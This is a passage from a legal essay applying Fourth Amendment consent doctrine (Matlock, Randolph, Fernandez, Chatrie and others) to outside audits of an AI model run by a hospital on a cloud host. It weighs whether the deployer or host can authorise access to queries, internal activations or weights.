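Justice Breyer supplied the fifth vote, but on narrow grounds. If he had to choose between a rule that one occupant's consent is always enough and a rule that it never is, he would choose the first. He joined Souter because the Fourth Amendment requires only that a search be reasonable in all the circumstances. Here the police were looking only for evidence, and Scott had refused in person. They did not claim that he was about to destroy anything, and they could probably have secured the house and waited for a warrant. Breyer wrote that if those facts changed significantly, the result should change too.

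Breyer had domestic abuse particularly in mind. A possible victim who invites an officer in may be afraid to be left alone with her abuser, or may be willing to talk now but might not be later. He thought it would ordinarily be reasonable for the officer to accept such an invitation even if the other occupant objected.

Justice Stevens joined the majority for a different reason. He wrote that only the husband's decision would have counted when the states adopted the Fourth Amendment. Spouses are now equal partners, so neither can override the other's refusal. Justice Scalia, dissenting, replied that equality doesn't determine which spouse should prevail when they disagree. One could just as well conclude that a husband can no longer obstruct his wife's decision to let the police in.

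### Roberts on shared computers and locked suitcases

Roberts, in a dissent that Scalia joined, thought the majority was protecting social expectations instead of privacy, which is what the Constitution protects. In his view, once someone shares a secret, a document or a room, it stays private only as long as the other person chooses. A criminal can't stop a friend from passing on his plans to the police by being in the room and objecting, and Roberts saw no reason to treat a house differently.

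One of Roberts's examples was two roommates who share a computer, one of whom keeps pirated software on a shared drive. The one who saved it may assume that his roommate won't tell the government, but he has given up his privacy toward that roommate by saving it there. Roberts wrote that anyone who wants sole control over his belongings can keep them where the other person has no access, such as in a private room or a locked suitcase under a bed. Scott Randolph had drawn the same distinction, describing his law office in the house as solely under his control.

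Souter answered in a footnote that it was a "false equation" to treat letting police into a home over a co-tenant's objection like reporting a secret, because the law gives the privacy of a dwelling special protection. He did not say whether Roberts was right about the computer, and that omission mattered in later cases.

Roberts also doubted that visitors behave as Souter supposed. A close friend of one roommate might go in despite the other's objection, and so might a guest who had travelled a long way or one whom two of three housemates wanted to see. He wrote that the majority had only a hunch about how people act in an unusual situation. He also argued that the rule's protection depended on luck, because it covered an occupant at the door but not one napping or watching television in the next room. The rule might also leave the occupant who had asked for help behind a closed door with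 the person she had accused.

Souter conceded that he was drawing a fine line. Matlock had been in a car nearby, and Edward Rodriguez had been asleep in the apartment where police found him, yet neither man's likely objection had counted. Souter defended the line as easy for officers to apply. If they had to look for people who might object, every case would involve a dispute over whether they had looked hard enough. Many suspects agree to a search when police ask, so it isn't safe to assume that an occupant who wasn't asked would have refused. But Souter warned that the other occupant's consent might not be enough if police had removed a potential objector from the entrance to avoid his objection.

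If privacy is the only concern, Roberts's argument is hard to answer. Scott had no more privacy from his wife while standing in front of the house than he would have had asleep upstairs. The majority's rule is easier to defend as a limit on police conduct, because it stops officers from ignoring a person who is telling them to stay out of his home.

### When police take the objector away

In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a search that began after police had removed the occupant who refused to let them in. In October 2009, Los Angeles police investigating a violent robbery saw a man run into an apartment building, then heard screams. Roxanne Rojas answered the door of one apartment holding a baby, with blood on her shirt and a large bump on her nose. An officer asked her to step outside so that he could check the apartment for other people. Walter Fernandez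 then came to the door and told the officers that he knew his rights and they had no right to come in. They suspected that he had beaten Rojas, so they took him out and arrested him. The robbery victim identified him as the attacker.

About an hour after the arrest, a detective went back and asked Rojas whether he could search. She agreed, first orally and then in writing. The police found ammunition, a knife and clothes that the robbery suspect had worn, and Rojas's four-year-old son showed them where Fernandez had hidden a sawed-off shotgun. Fernandez received a 14-year sentence.

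The justices upheld the search by six votes to three. Fernandez had argued that his absence shouldn't count against him because the police had caused it, and he relied on Souter's warning about removing an objector. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, read that warning as applying only to removals that are not objectively reasonable. An officer's private motive doesn't matter if the removal was justified. Fernandez did not dispute that the police had good grounds to take him outside and arrest him, so he was in the same position as someone who was absent for any other reason.

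Fernandez also argued that his refusal should last until he withdrew it. Alito returned to Souter's example of the caller, who would be much more willing to accept an invitation if the objector was known to be in jail. He then listed the questions that courts would face if refusals lasted. If a husband objected to a search and then went to prison for 15 years, could he still prevent his wife from consenting in the tenth? Could someone object in advance with a sign outside the house or a notice to the chief of police, much as a developer might refuse an audit by letter? Would the objection bind officers who had never heard of it? Courts don't have to answer these questions if a refusal counts only while the person is there to make it. Alito also thought that Fernandez's rule would show disrespect for Rojas's independence, because a man who had beaten her would control who could enter her home.

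Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought that *Randolph* plainly covered the case, because Fernandez had been at home when he refused and the police surely remembered his refusal an hour later. She rejected the idea that people need to respect a housemate's wishes only while he is there to enforce them. In any case, she wrote, social visitors, unlike the police, don't handcuff a tenant or search his home for evidence. She also found difficulties in Alito's rule, such as whether a refusal lapses when the person goes to answer the phone or use the bathroom.

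Ginsburg thought a warrant would solve all these practical problems. The police had grounds for one and could have got it quickly, since many states let officers apply by phone or electronically. Alito replied that a search with valid consent is lawful whether or not the police could have got a warrant. Ginsburg also doubted that Rojas had felt free to refuse. Rojas had testified that an officer told her the investigation would determine whether police took her children away. The trial judge found no coercion, although he accepted that she might have felt pressured.

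Scalia joined Alito's opinion but added that he would have found the case harder if property law allowed one joint tenant to bar another's guests. The few authorities he found mostly suggested that a guest commits no trespass by entering with one tenant's permission, even if the other forbids it. If that is right, the protection in *Randolph* comes from the Fourth Amendment alone, and Scott Randolph might have had no property-law claim against an ordinary visitor whom Janet had invited.

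### How close does the objector have to be?

Alito accepted that courts would sometimes have to decide where the premises end. The Ninth Circuit (2024) faced that question in *United States v. Parkins*, where a man's girlfriend had consented to a search of his apartment while police detained him nearby. Rutherford (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Announces Adoption of 'Premises Rule' for Co-Tenant Consent-to-Search Analysis*, reports that he yelled to her, "Don't let the cops in, and don't talk to them." The judges held that her consent did not justify the search, because he had expressly refused and was in the immediate vicinity. He did not need to be standing in the doorway. His position was similar to Matlock's in the squad car, except that Matlock had not refused.

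An occupant's objection can also come too late. In a Colorado Supreme Court case, a wife let officers in to collect drugs she had found in her husband's travel bag and hidden in the garage. Her husband, Kirk Williams, was at home but did not object until the officers were inside and taking the drugs. The court held that he had objected too late to benefit from *Randolph*.

### Storage units and hard drives

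In both *Randolph* and *Fernandez*, police searched a home. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a refusal counts anywhere else.

*United States v. Murphy*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit opinion by Judge Reinhardt, concerned storage units in Oregon that Dennis Roper rented. Roper kept business equipment there and let Stephen Murphy live in them. When Murphy opened one unit's door, an officer saw a working methamphetamine laboratory and arrested him. Murphy refused to allow a search. Two hours later, with Murphy gone, police arrested Roper on outstanding warrants, and he consented to the search in writing without knowing that Murphy had refused.

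The government argued that Roper's consent should prevail because he paid the rent. Reinhardt rejected this, finding that Murphy shared authority over the units because he had a key, kept his belongings there and received visitors. He considered it irrelevant that a storage unit is not an ordinary home, since it was the closest thing Murphy had to one. Reinhardt also wrote that *Randolph* should not be limited to residences. He reasoned that the right to refuse came from common authority, which the Supreme Court had already applied to the duffel bag in *Frazier*, and that the Fourth Amendment also protects business offices.

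Reinhardt also held that Murphy's refusal remained in force after his arrest, but *Fernandez* rejected that part of the ruling. Alito cited it as the contrary view, against decisions from four other circuits. The Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights Fourth Amendment Unreasonable Search*, a summary of the law on consent, now follows *Fernandez*, under which a refusal stops counting once police have lawfully removed the person who made it. On the same facts today, police could rely on Roper's consent. *Fernandez* did not address, and so did not overturn, Reinhardt's view that the rule extends beyond homes. But that view was only a second reason for a result that no longer stands, and the case concerned a place where Murphy slept.

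The Third Circuit rejected that view two years after *Murphy*. In *United States v. King* (Hardiman, 2010), state troopers went to Richard King's home with a warrant to arrest a woman who lived with him. She agreed to let them take her computer. King, who had installed a hard drive in it, told the troopers that the drive was his and asked to remove it. They refused and took the computer with the drive inside. Agents got a warrant before they searched the computer, so King's objection concerned the seizure.

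Hardiman recognised that neither Supreme Court decision settled the matter. White's rule in *Matlock* covered belongings, but the defendant there was absent, and *Randolph* involved a defendant who was present but whose house was being searched. Hardiman therefore compared the opinions in *Randolph*, where Roberts had written that a person who saves files on a shared computer gives up his privacy toward the other user. Souter objected to treating a home like a secret but did not dispute Roberts's point about secrets and belongings, which Hardiman took as implied agreement. He also relied on Souter's references to doors and dwellings and on Breyer's insistence that the ruling was specific to its facts.

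The court in King concluded that the Randolph rule does not extend beyond the home. It reasoned that a computer is a personal effect even when it is in the objector's own house. King had put his drive, without password protection, into a woman's computer that they both used, so he had assumed the risk that she would hand it over.

Judge Fuentes agreed that the seizure was lawful, but only because King might have destroyed the evidence before the troopers could get a warrant. He didn't want to draw a rule about belongings from Souter's silence in a case about a house. He imagined two people who share a footlocker in which one of them keeps compromising but legal photographs of himself. Under Hardiman's rule, police could search it with the other person's consent even if the person in the photographs stood there objecting. Hardiman answered that the objector could put the photographs in a locked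 container inside the footlocker, just as a computer user can set a password, and he cited *Trulock v. Freeh*. Fuentes thought separate locks would be impractical in some shared spaces, such as a storage unit that two people lease together.

Fuentes was right that one footnote is weak support for a rule about computers. Hardiman's result fits better with the structure of Souter's argument, in which neither of two equal occupants can overrule the other, so the special protection of the home decides the case. A hard drive has no such protection to settle the dispute. But the Fourth Amendment names "effects" alongside houses, and police usually need a warrant to open a closed container, so a disputed consent could also leave them without permission to search a hard drive.

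The trend is against extending *Randolph*. Smith's textbook *Criminal Procedure* (2022) says that it is good law but that courts are unlikely to apply it to new kinds of facts. Souter had retired before *Fernandez*, and Kennedy and Breyer, who had voted with him in *Randolph* (2006), joined Alito's opinion.

The Eleventh Circuit has twice upheld computer searches based on a wife's consent. In the first case, according to Justia's *United States v. Watkins* (2014), there were problems with the husband's own consent, but his wife had agreed to a full search and he failed to show that the search violated *Randolph*. In the second, which involved the husband who routinely deleted his browsing history, the court also assumed for the sake of argument that he could object under *Randolph*, according to Justia's *United States v. Thomas* (2016). It found no violation because the officers had stopped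 when he seemed to object. The detective could still use what he had already found to get a warrant for the rest.

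## Do these consent rules bind an AI audit as law?

In all of these cases the searchers were police officers or federal agents. The hospital's auditor is a private firm, and the Fourth Amendment restrains only state action, meaning conduct by the government or its agents. If a private auditor searched the model in a way that would be plainly unlawful for the police, the developer would have no constitutional claim, though it might have one under contract or trade-secret law. *Matlock* and *Randolph* can bind an audit as law only if the auditor acts for the government and the audit intrudes on something in which the developer has a protected interest.

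### When a private searcher acts for the government

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents. Other rules made testing optional after lesser incidents, but they overrode conflicting union agreements and gave the government a right to the results. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because officials had done so much to encourage them. It upheld all the tests as reasonable without a warrant.

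The Supreme Court has not set a general test, so the circuits have written their own, as Lu explains. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The First Circuit also weighs how far officials instigated or controlled the search. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, it is enough that the private party performed a public function, acted under government compulsion or cooperated with the government.

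Most recent disputes concern cloud companies that scan customers' files for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires them to report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but doesn't require them to look. Dropbox had promised to tell the Center what it found, and the Center had agreed to supply detection software in return. Writing for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Adam Blocker*, Judge Easterbrook (2026) doubted that this made Dropbox a government agent, because Dropbox still chose for itself whether to search and had an obvious business reason to keep such material off its service. He noted that FedEx regularly tells federal agents about drugs it finds in parcels, and that courts still treat its searches as private.

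Lu makes the same distinction for AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with possible malicious uses. Lu thinks a cloud company would remain a private party if it only had to report what it already knew, but not if it had to look through customers' training data. The large cloud companies have given no public sign that they look through this data now, so they would struggle to argue that they were doing it for their own reasons.

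### Four audits

When the hospital hires a private auditor, *Matlock* and *Randolph* are only a comparison, because nobody in government asked for the audit and the hospital has its own reasons for wanting it. The question is harder for a public hospital. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court treated the staff of a state hospital as government actors when they tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. A county hospital's audit would likewise be state action, but sending letters through its own account and reading the replies would hardly intrude on anything the developer keeps from its customers.

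The private auditor may later hand its results to a regulator. Under the private search doctrine, officials can look at whatever a private searcher has already seen, but they need a warrant or some other justification to go further. Judge Thacker (2026), in *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, applied that limit for the Fourth Circuit. Google's software had matched 156 files in Lowers's account to its list of apparent abuse images by comparing hashes, short strings of characters calculated from each file. Google's staff opened 31 of them. A Virginia detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant. Thacker held that this was an unlawful search, because a hash doesn't reveal what an image shows. The Second and Ninth Circuits agree, while the Fifth and Sixth have ruled the other way. On Thacker's reasoning, if an auditor read only a few of the developer's files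 and gave them all to a regulator, the regulator would need a warrant to open the unread ones, provided the developer had a protected interest in them.

A government evaluator invited by the host is a state actor, so whether the consent rules bind it as law depends on what it does. An evaluator that only opens an account on a public service and sends questions does not seem to be conducting a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a plain-clothes detective had not searched a bookshop by browsing the magazines on display and buying two. If the host lets the evaluator open the weights, and the developer has a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, that is a warrantless search, and the government would need the host's consent to justify it. *Matlock* would then apply as law, but *Randolph* probably would not, because the Third Circuit ruled in *King* that it covers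 only homes.

If a statute requires the developer to hire a private auditor, specifies what the auditor examines and sends the report to a regulator, the audit looks much like the railroads' tests in *Skinner*. An auditor with enough official duties might even count as part of the government. The Tenth Circuit reached that conclusion in 2016 about the National Center, which has a federal charter, public money and a role set by statute. The Fifth Circuit disagrees, and Easterbrook assumed the point without deciding it. But the auditor's power to look comes from the statute, so the developer would have to argue that the statute authorises unreasonable searches. *Matlock* would matter only if the auditor went beyond the statute and relied on a host's or a hospital's permission.

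A government agency may test a model that it uses itself. Although it is a state actor, it needs nobody's consent to read its own records or question the model through its own account. Thacker explains that in *United States v. Simons* (2000), an employee at a division of the CIA had no privacy in his internet use at work because the government was his employer and had warned him that it would monitor him. A developer that signs a contract letting an agency test its model has received much the same warning. The agency would have a weaker case if it ran the model on an isolated network and broke into files that the developer had sealed. That might be a search, and White did not consider in *Matlock* whether a government body that shares something can consent to its own search of the other sharer's part, so the consent cases offer only a comparison there.

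### Does a developer have privacy in weights on a host's computers?

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights, but these weights are stored on another company's machines. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a subscriber dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

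The doctrine in *Miller* resembles assumption of risk in *Matlock*, but it is much harsher on the person who shares. Under *Matlock*, the government must show that someone with common authority agreed to the search, but under *Miller* there is no search, so the government needs no consent. If the doctrine covered weights, a host could show them to the government without meeting any of the conditions in *Matlock*'s footnote 7.

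In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the justices refused to extend the doctrine to a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. Such records reveal far more about a person than bank slips do, and people don't truly choose to share them, because carrying a phone is part of modern life. The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a Virginia credit union robbery had obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Six justices agreed that obtaining two hours of Okello Chatrie's location records was a search. The government stressed that he had chosen to turn on the feature that recorded his location. Justice Kagan replied for the majority that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice. The justices left the Fourth Circuit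 to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful.

A developer can't simply rely on this reasoning. It chose its host, negotiated the terms and earns money from the arrangement, and its weights don't record anyone's visits to a doctor or a church. But Kagan also wrote that users reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even when stored on Google's servers. Weights are more like a document in rented storage than a bank's records of its customers.

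Justice Alito, dissenting, emphasised that the bank in *Miller* was not a neutral custodian, because it used the customer's information in its own business. A host that runs a model and bills hospitals for the replies does the same. But Chatrie won even though Google also used his records for its own purposes.

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would drop the test of reasonable expectations and ask whether the data were Chatrie's "effects". He thought they were, because Chatrie could edit, export or delete the records, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access. Giving car keys to a valet, he wrote, doesn't make the car any less yours. A developer whose weights are on Amazon Bedrock has no access to the account that holds them, so it can't edit or delete that copy itself. It would have to rely on a contractual right to keep others out, which Gorsuch regarded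 as the most important part of ownership.

The developer's claim is much weaker for information about how people use the model. Alito pointed out that the police had received a spreadsheet of facts drawn from Google's files, and he argued that people don't own the facts about their own movements. The majority was not persuaded when those facts were a person's whereabouts. But a host's figures on computing time and payments resemble the phone company's records in *Smith*, and Lu expects them to remain unprotected even if the content of customers' files is protected.

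No court appears to have decided the question for model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), which predates *Chatrie* by eight weeks, found no federal ruling even on whether people have privacy in their chatbot histories. State courts may also be less protective of privacy than Kagan. Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Since *Chatrie*, the developer probably has the better argument about the weights, at least where its contract forbids the host to share them.

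### If the hosting contract allows disclosure

Some contracts let the host inspect and share what it stores. Google's privacy policy warned Lowers that Google might analyse his files for illegal content. Thacker held that this reduced his privacy without ending it. Google's access did not extend to the police, just as a housekeeper's access to a hotel room does not. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), a law firm's reading of the decision, advises hosts not to rely on their own terms when the police ask for customers' files, and to insist on proper legal process, usually a warrant.

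Easterbrook took the opposite view in *Blocker* two months later. Blocker had accepted Dropbox's terms, which said that it could examine files for illegal use and disclose them for certain purposes. The terms said only that Dropbox "may" inspect files, but Easterbrook considered this irrelevant, since "you may search my house" is consent whether or not a search follows. Consent also doesn't have to destroy all privacy, since a driver who lets an officer open the boot of his car can still keep the neighbours out of it. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, had earlier argued that a contract between private parties cannot define anyone's rights against the government, and that this is as true of third-party consent as of the other doctrines.

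In *Blocker*, the customer himself consented in advance. If a developer signed similar terms, a court that followed Easterbrook wouldn't need to ask whether the host had common authority, because the developer would already have agreed. The usual objection that nobody reads the fine print would also be weak if the developer's lawyers had negotiated the terms. In *Chatrie*, Kagan rejected the claim that Google's users had assumed the risk of sharing their movements, but she did not decide whether accepting a company's terms can amount to consent.

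### Whether encryption adds anything

A developer may also encrypt its weights, or use confidential computing so that even the host can't read them. According to Lu, the law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from a reader who works out the meaning.

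His critics reply that a clever or well-educated person may decipher a simple code or translate a letter, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does. One federal trial court has compared encrypted files to things in an opaque container. Another treated passwords and encryption as favouring a laptop owner's privacy, but upheld the search on other grounds. Lu agrees with the critics and adds that encrypting files is a deliberate step to keep them private, whereas phone users leave location records without trying.

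The dispute may matter less for weights than it seems. Even if Kerr is right, the government would still need a lawful way to get the encrypted file from the host. Encryption would help the developer most against a host that claimed it was free to show the weights to anyone, because a host without the key has never been able to see them.

### Inspections of businesses

Regulators often want to inspect businesses they don't suspect of a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco prosecuted a tenant who had refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that inspectors normally need one if the occupant refuses, since the occupant otherwise can't tell whether the law requires the inspection or where its limits are. But an inspector can get the warrant by showing that a flat is due for inspection under reasonable standards, such as the age of the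 building, without showing that the particular flat probably breaks the rules. A companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, extended the warrant requirement to a locked commercial warehouse. On this reasoning, a regulator might get a warrant to inspect a developer because its model had passed a certain size, without evidence that the model was dangerous.

A subpoena can replace a warrant when officers want records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The safeguard is modest, since officers can issue the subpoena themselves and a judge or other neutral official becomes involved only if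 the hotel objects.

Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard in which police found stolen vehicles. The justices reasoned that people who enter a heavily regulated trade expect less privacy. They set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion much as a warrant would. Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Patel* that the Court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. She refused to add hotels, despite their long history of regulation, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

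AI development might one day qualify as a closely regulated industry, even though it is new. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Supreme Court said it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. A developer that has published warnings about catastrophic risk would also find it harder to argue that its business, like a hotel, poses no significant risk to the public. But a duty to publish safety plans or report incidents is much less extensive than the detailed rules that govern a mine.

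Showing that warrantless audits are necessary would be harder. Inspectors surprise junkyards because stolen parts move quickly, whereas a white-box study of a model takes weeks and usually needs the developer's help. Surprise might be useful if a developer were likely to delete its logs, but a regulator could order it to preserve them. For now, a court would probably require a warrant or a chance to object first. Without either, a regulator could still ask for consent, but would then have to show that the person who gave it had the authority to do so.

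### What a developer would gain by winning

Suppose a government evaluator opened the weights with the host's permission, and a court later ruled that the host had no right to give it. Excluding the evidence would help the developer only if prosecutors wanted to use it against the developer at a criminal trial. Companies can benefit from exclusion. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court stopped prosecutors from using what they had learned by unlawfully taking a firm's papers. But an audit is much more likely to end in a published report, a lost contract or a civil fine. Exclusion cannot undo the publication of a report, and courts have mostly refused to exclude evidence outside criminal trials, as the Supreme Court did in a civil tax case, *United States v. Janis* (1976).

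Even defendants in criminal cases often prove a violation and gain nothing. Lowers persuaded the Fourth Circuit that the detective had searched his files unlawfully, but his 96-month sentence stood. Officers found the evidence against him months later, after he had moved to another state and agreed to let them search his phone and laptop, and Judge Thacker thought its link to the first search was too weak to exclude it. In *Chatrie*, Justice Alito wrote that the defendant's chances of keeping the evidence out were "virtually zero", because the police had relied in good faith on a warrant. Justice Kagan left that question to the Fourth Circuit.

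Suing for damages is not much more promising. The federal statute section 1983 allows suits against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights, but officials have immunity unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The agents in *Trulock* escaped liability because no earlier case had done so, and an official who opened a model's weights probably would too. Suits against federal officials depend on *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court made *Bivens* almost impossible to extend to new situations.

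A developer would do better to ask a court to stop the audit before it began, or to order the return of any copies, since money can't make weights secret again. But the developer would have to learn about the audit in time, and on a service such as Bedrock it would depend on the host to tell it.

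## Does a deployer or cloud host share enough control to consent?

*Matlock* might govern because the auditor works for the government or because the companies agree to settle their dispute by its rules. If so, whether the hospital or its host may admit the auditor depends on what the auditor wants to see. The Supreme Court asked in *Matlock* whether Gayle Graff had a sufficient relationship to the east bedroom, not to the whole house. Different companies likewise control different parts of a deployed model, and a company that can open one part may have no authority over another.

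### What the hospital can open by itself

The hospital's own records are the easiest part, because the developer has little or no claim to them and the hospital hardly needs to rely on *Matlock*. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, in an August 2025 version of AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, support this. Customers keep their rights in what they send and own what the model returns, and Anthropic must treat both as the customer's confidential information. Patients may object to an auditor reading their letters, but those objections don't belong to the developer.

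If the auditor wants to send new letters through the hospital's account, the developer has more reason to object, because the auditor would then be using the developer's model. White's four conditions matter in that case.

Mutual use is easy to show. The hospital runs several thousand letters a week through the model for its own purposes, and the developer earns money from it. Unlike a hotel maid, who has no use for the room she cleans, the hospital depends on the model every day.

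Joint access or control for most purposes is harder to show, since the hospital can't see inside the model or alter the version that other customers use. But it decides nearly everything that matters within its own account, including the instructions and who may send letters. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* explains that using a model requires permission for that particular action as well as a login. The hospital could therefore give the auditor a login that only allows sending letters.

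It is also reasonable to recognise the hospital's right to let an outsider do this. Anthropic's terms allow customers to build its models into products for their own users, so people Anthropic has never vetted question the models every day with a deployer's permission. The developer may dislike that the auditor is looking for faults, but the police Graff let in were looking for stolen money. A developer that sells model access to thousands of organisations also assumes the risk that one of them will let a critic question the model.

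The weights are different because the hospital only uses them to get outputs, which doesn't entitle it to let an auditor inspect them. The developer has deliberately denied the hospital access to the weights, so under the reasoning in *Trulock*, it has not accepted the risk that the hospital will show them to anyone. The weights also differ from the compartments of the shared duffel bag in *Frazier*, to which the hospital might compare them, because Frazier's cousin had the whole bag in his house and the hospital has never had the weight files.

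A version that the hospital has fine-tuned falls in between. The hospital supplied the training examples and is the only user of the result, so it has at least as good a claim to let the auditor question this version as it does with the original. It can also give the auditor the examples. But fine-tuning either adjusts the developer's weights or adds a smaller set of numbers that work only alongside them. A commercial service normally gives the customer access to neither, so the hospital can't let the auditor inspect the fine-tuned model's internals, most of which are still the developer's.

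That changes if the hospital starts from a model whose weights are openly available. AWS's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* describes development teams that keep their trained weights in their own cloud storage and import them into Bedrock to run. A hospital that worked this way could give the auditor the weights.

### Five thousand letters and one more request

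The difference between questions and weights becomes clearer in a worked audit of the hospital's model. All the numbers in it are invented.

The auditor prepares 5,000 patient records in 2,500 matched pairs, like the paired letters in the earlier example. The hospital creates a login for the auditor, who runs the records through the hospital's account using the hospital's usual instructions. In 2,300 pairs, both records get the same mark. The other 200 split 130 to 70 in favour of one ethnic group. That is more than four standard deviations from an even split, so the auditor has good evidence that background affects the marks.

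To find out why, the auditor asks the host to run the 400 records from the 200 split pairs again and save the values the model computes inside each layer. If each record contains 500 word fragments, and the model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 values per fragment, the host must save 500 million values per record and 200 billion in total.

If the hospital's permission is enough for anything, it is enough for the matched records. The hospital already sends letters like these through an account it controls, and the auditor receives the same kind of answer that the doctors get. Hosts also expect customers to run tests. In an earlier version of its service terms, AWS let customers benchmark its services, or have someone else do so, if they disclosed everything needed to repeat the test.

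To see the internal values, the auditor needs permission from a company that has access to them. The hospital's agreement adds nothing to the host's authority, because the hospital has no authority over those values. The request also comes close to asking for the weights. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of values by a grid of weights. If the auditor can see the list before and after one of these multiplications, every word fragment supplies a set of equations about the grid. With 10,000 values going in, about 10,000 sufficiently different fragments would determine every weight in that grid, apart from rounding errors. Twenty records contain that many fragments. More records would be needed if fragments repeat, but the auditor has asked for 400.

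A careful auditor could ask for less. The host could save the values from a single layer, or run the auditor's classifier on its own machines and return only the score for each record. Either would answer much of the hospital's question while revealing far less of the developer's work, but the host would still have to look inside the model on an outsider's behalf.

### Is the host more than a landlord?

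If the host is like a landlord or a hotel manager, it can't admit the auditor under *Chapman* and *Stoner*. The comparison is natural because the developer does business on the host's machines, and the host maintains them and takes a fee or a share of the money. Kerr (2024), in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights*, thinks internet companies may well be like landlords toward the files that people store with them. Kerr also cites *United States v. Whitfield* (1991), in which FBI agents searched a 29-year-old man's bedroom with his mother's consent. The court of appeals in Washington, DC, held the search unlawful. As Kerr reads the decision, the agents could show at most that she had access to the room, not that she used it.

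But the host has much more control than most landlords. The landlord near Macon had to help an officer through a bathroom window because his tenant had locked the house. On Bedrock, only AWS can reach the accounts where copies of the model run, so the developer is shut out. The host can start those copies, move them between machines or delete them without asking. Kerr wonders whether it matters that files on a server are mixed with other people's and easy to move, and he leaves open whether a company can consent to a search of the files' contents.

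Kerr is more confident that a company can consent to a search of records it makes for itself. He thinks a phone company could consent to a search of its location records because it creates them and uses them to run its network, while subscribers can't normally access them. On this reasoning, a host could show an evaluator its own figures on how fast a model runs or how often it fails. The weights fit this category less easily because the developer created them and the host received them to provide a service.

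Courts have disagreed about whether people who hold someone else's property for a job can consent to a search of it. In *United States v. Barth* (1998), a federal judge in Texas ruled that a computer repairman could not consent to a search of a customer's hard drive, which he had only for a limited purpose and a limited time. A federal judge in Indiana took the opposite view in *United States v. Anderson* (2007), reasoning that the technicians had authority to access the computer. The Ninth Circuit had gone further in *United States v. Murphy* (1974), which is unrelated to the Murphy case about storage units. It let an employee consent to a search of his employer's locked warehouse, giving special weight to the fact that the employer had personally handed him the key.

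A host can argue that the developer gave it the key when it delivered the model. It might also cite *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), in which the Ninth Circuit let an employer consent to a search of an employee's office computer because the employer still controlled the machine, even if the employee kept personal things on it. The developer's files are likewise on machines the host owns.

These arguments are reasonable, but *Barth* fits better with the Supreme Court's hotel cases. An employer provides an office computer for its own work, and the employee in *Murphy* was at least part of the business whose warehouse he opened. By contrast, a host that only stores and runs a model is performing a service, and sole custody doesn't make that mutual use. Similarly, a parcel company doesn't share the use of a parcel's contents just because it alone can reach the parcel in its depot.

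The host's claim is stronger if it also uses the model, for example by routinely reworking the weights to run faster on its chips or by building its own products on the model. Its position would then be more like Graff's and less like the hotel clerk's. White's opinion in *Matlock* might also help the host slightly, because it allows consent from a person with common authority "or other sufficient relationship" to the place or thing. He didn't explain what other relationships would be sufficient, though the landlord's and the clerk's plainly weren't.

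### When the host locks itself out

The answer is easier if the weights are encrypted and only the developer holds the key. The host can't read the weights, so it has no access to share and can't plausibly claim that the developer accepted the risk of its letting others in. It is like the mother in *Block*, who had authority over the room but not the locked footlocker. The host could still show an evaluator the machines, or confirm which software is running on them, without exposing the weights.

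Whether a host can consent is less clear when the host itself built the controls that keep its staff out. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Mantle, the system that runs models on Bedrock. AWS staff cannot sign in to the machines because AWS left out the tools administrators normally use to do so. New software for running models must have a valid signature before it goes into service, and the parts that handle weights must also produce an attestation. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models run on Mantle.

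An engineer at AWS therefore can't let the auditor in, but the company might be able to. If AWS alone decides which software to approve, it could write, sign and deploy a version that saves the model's internal values. The developer could prevent this if it also had to approve each new version or if it controlled the release of a key.

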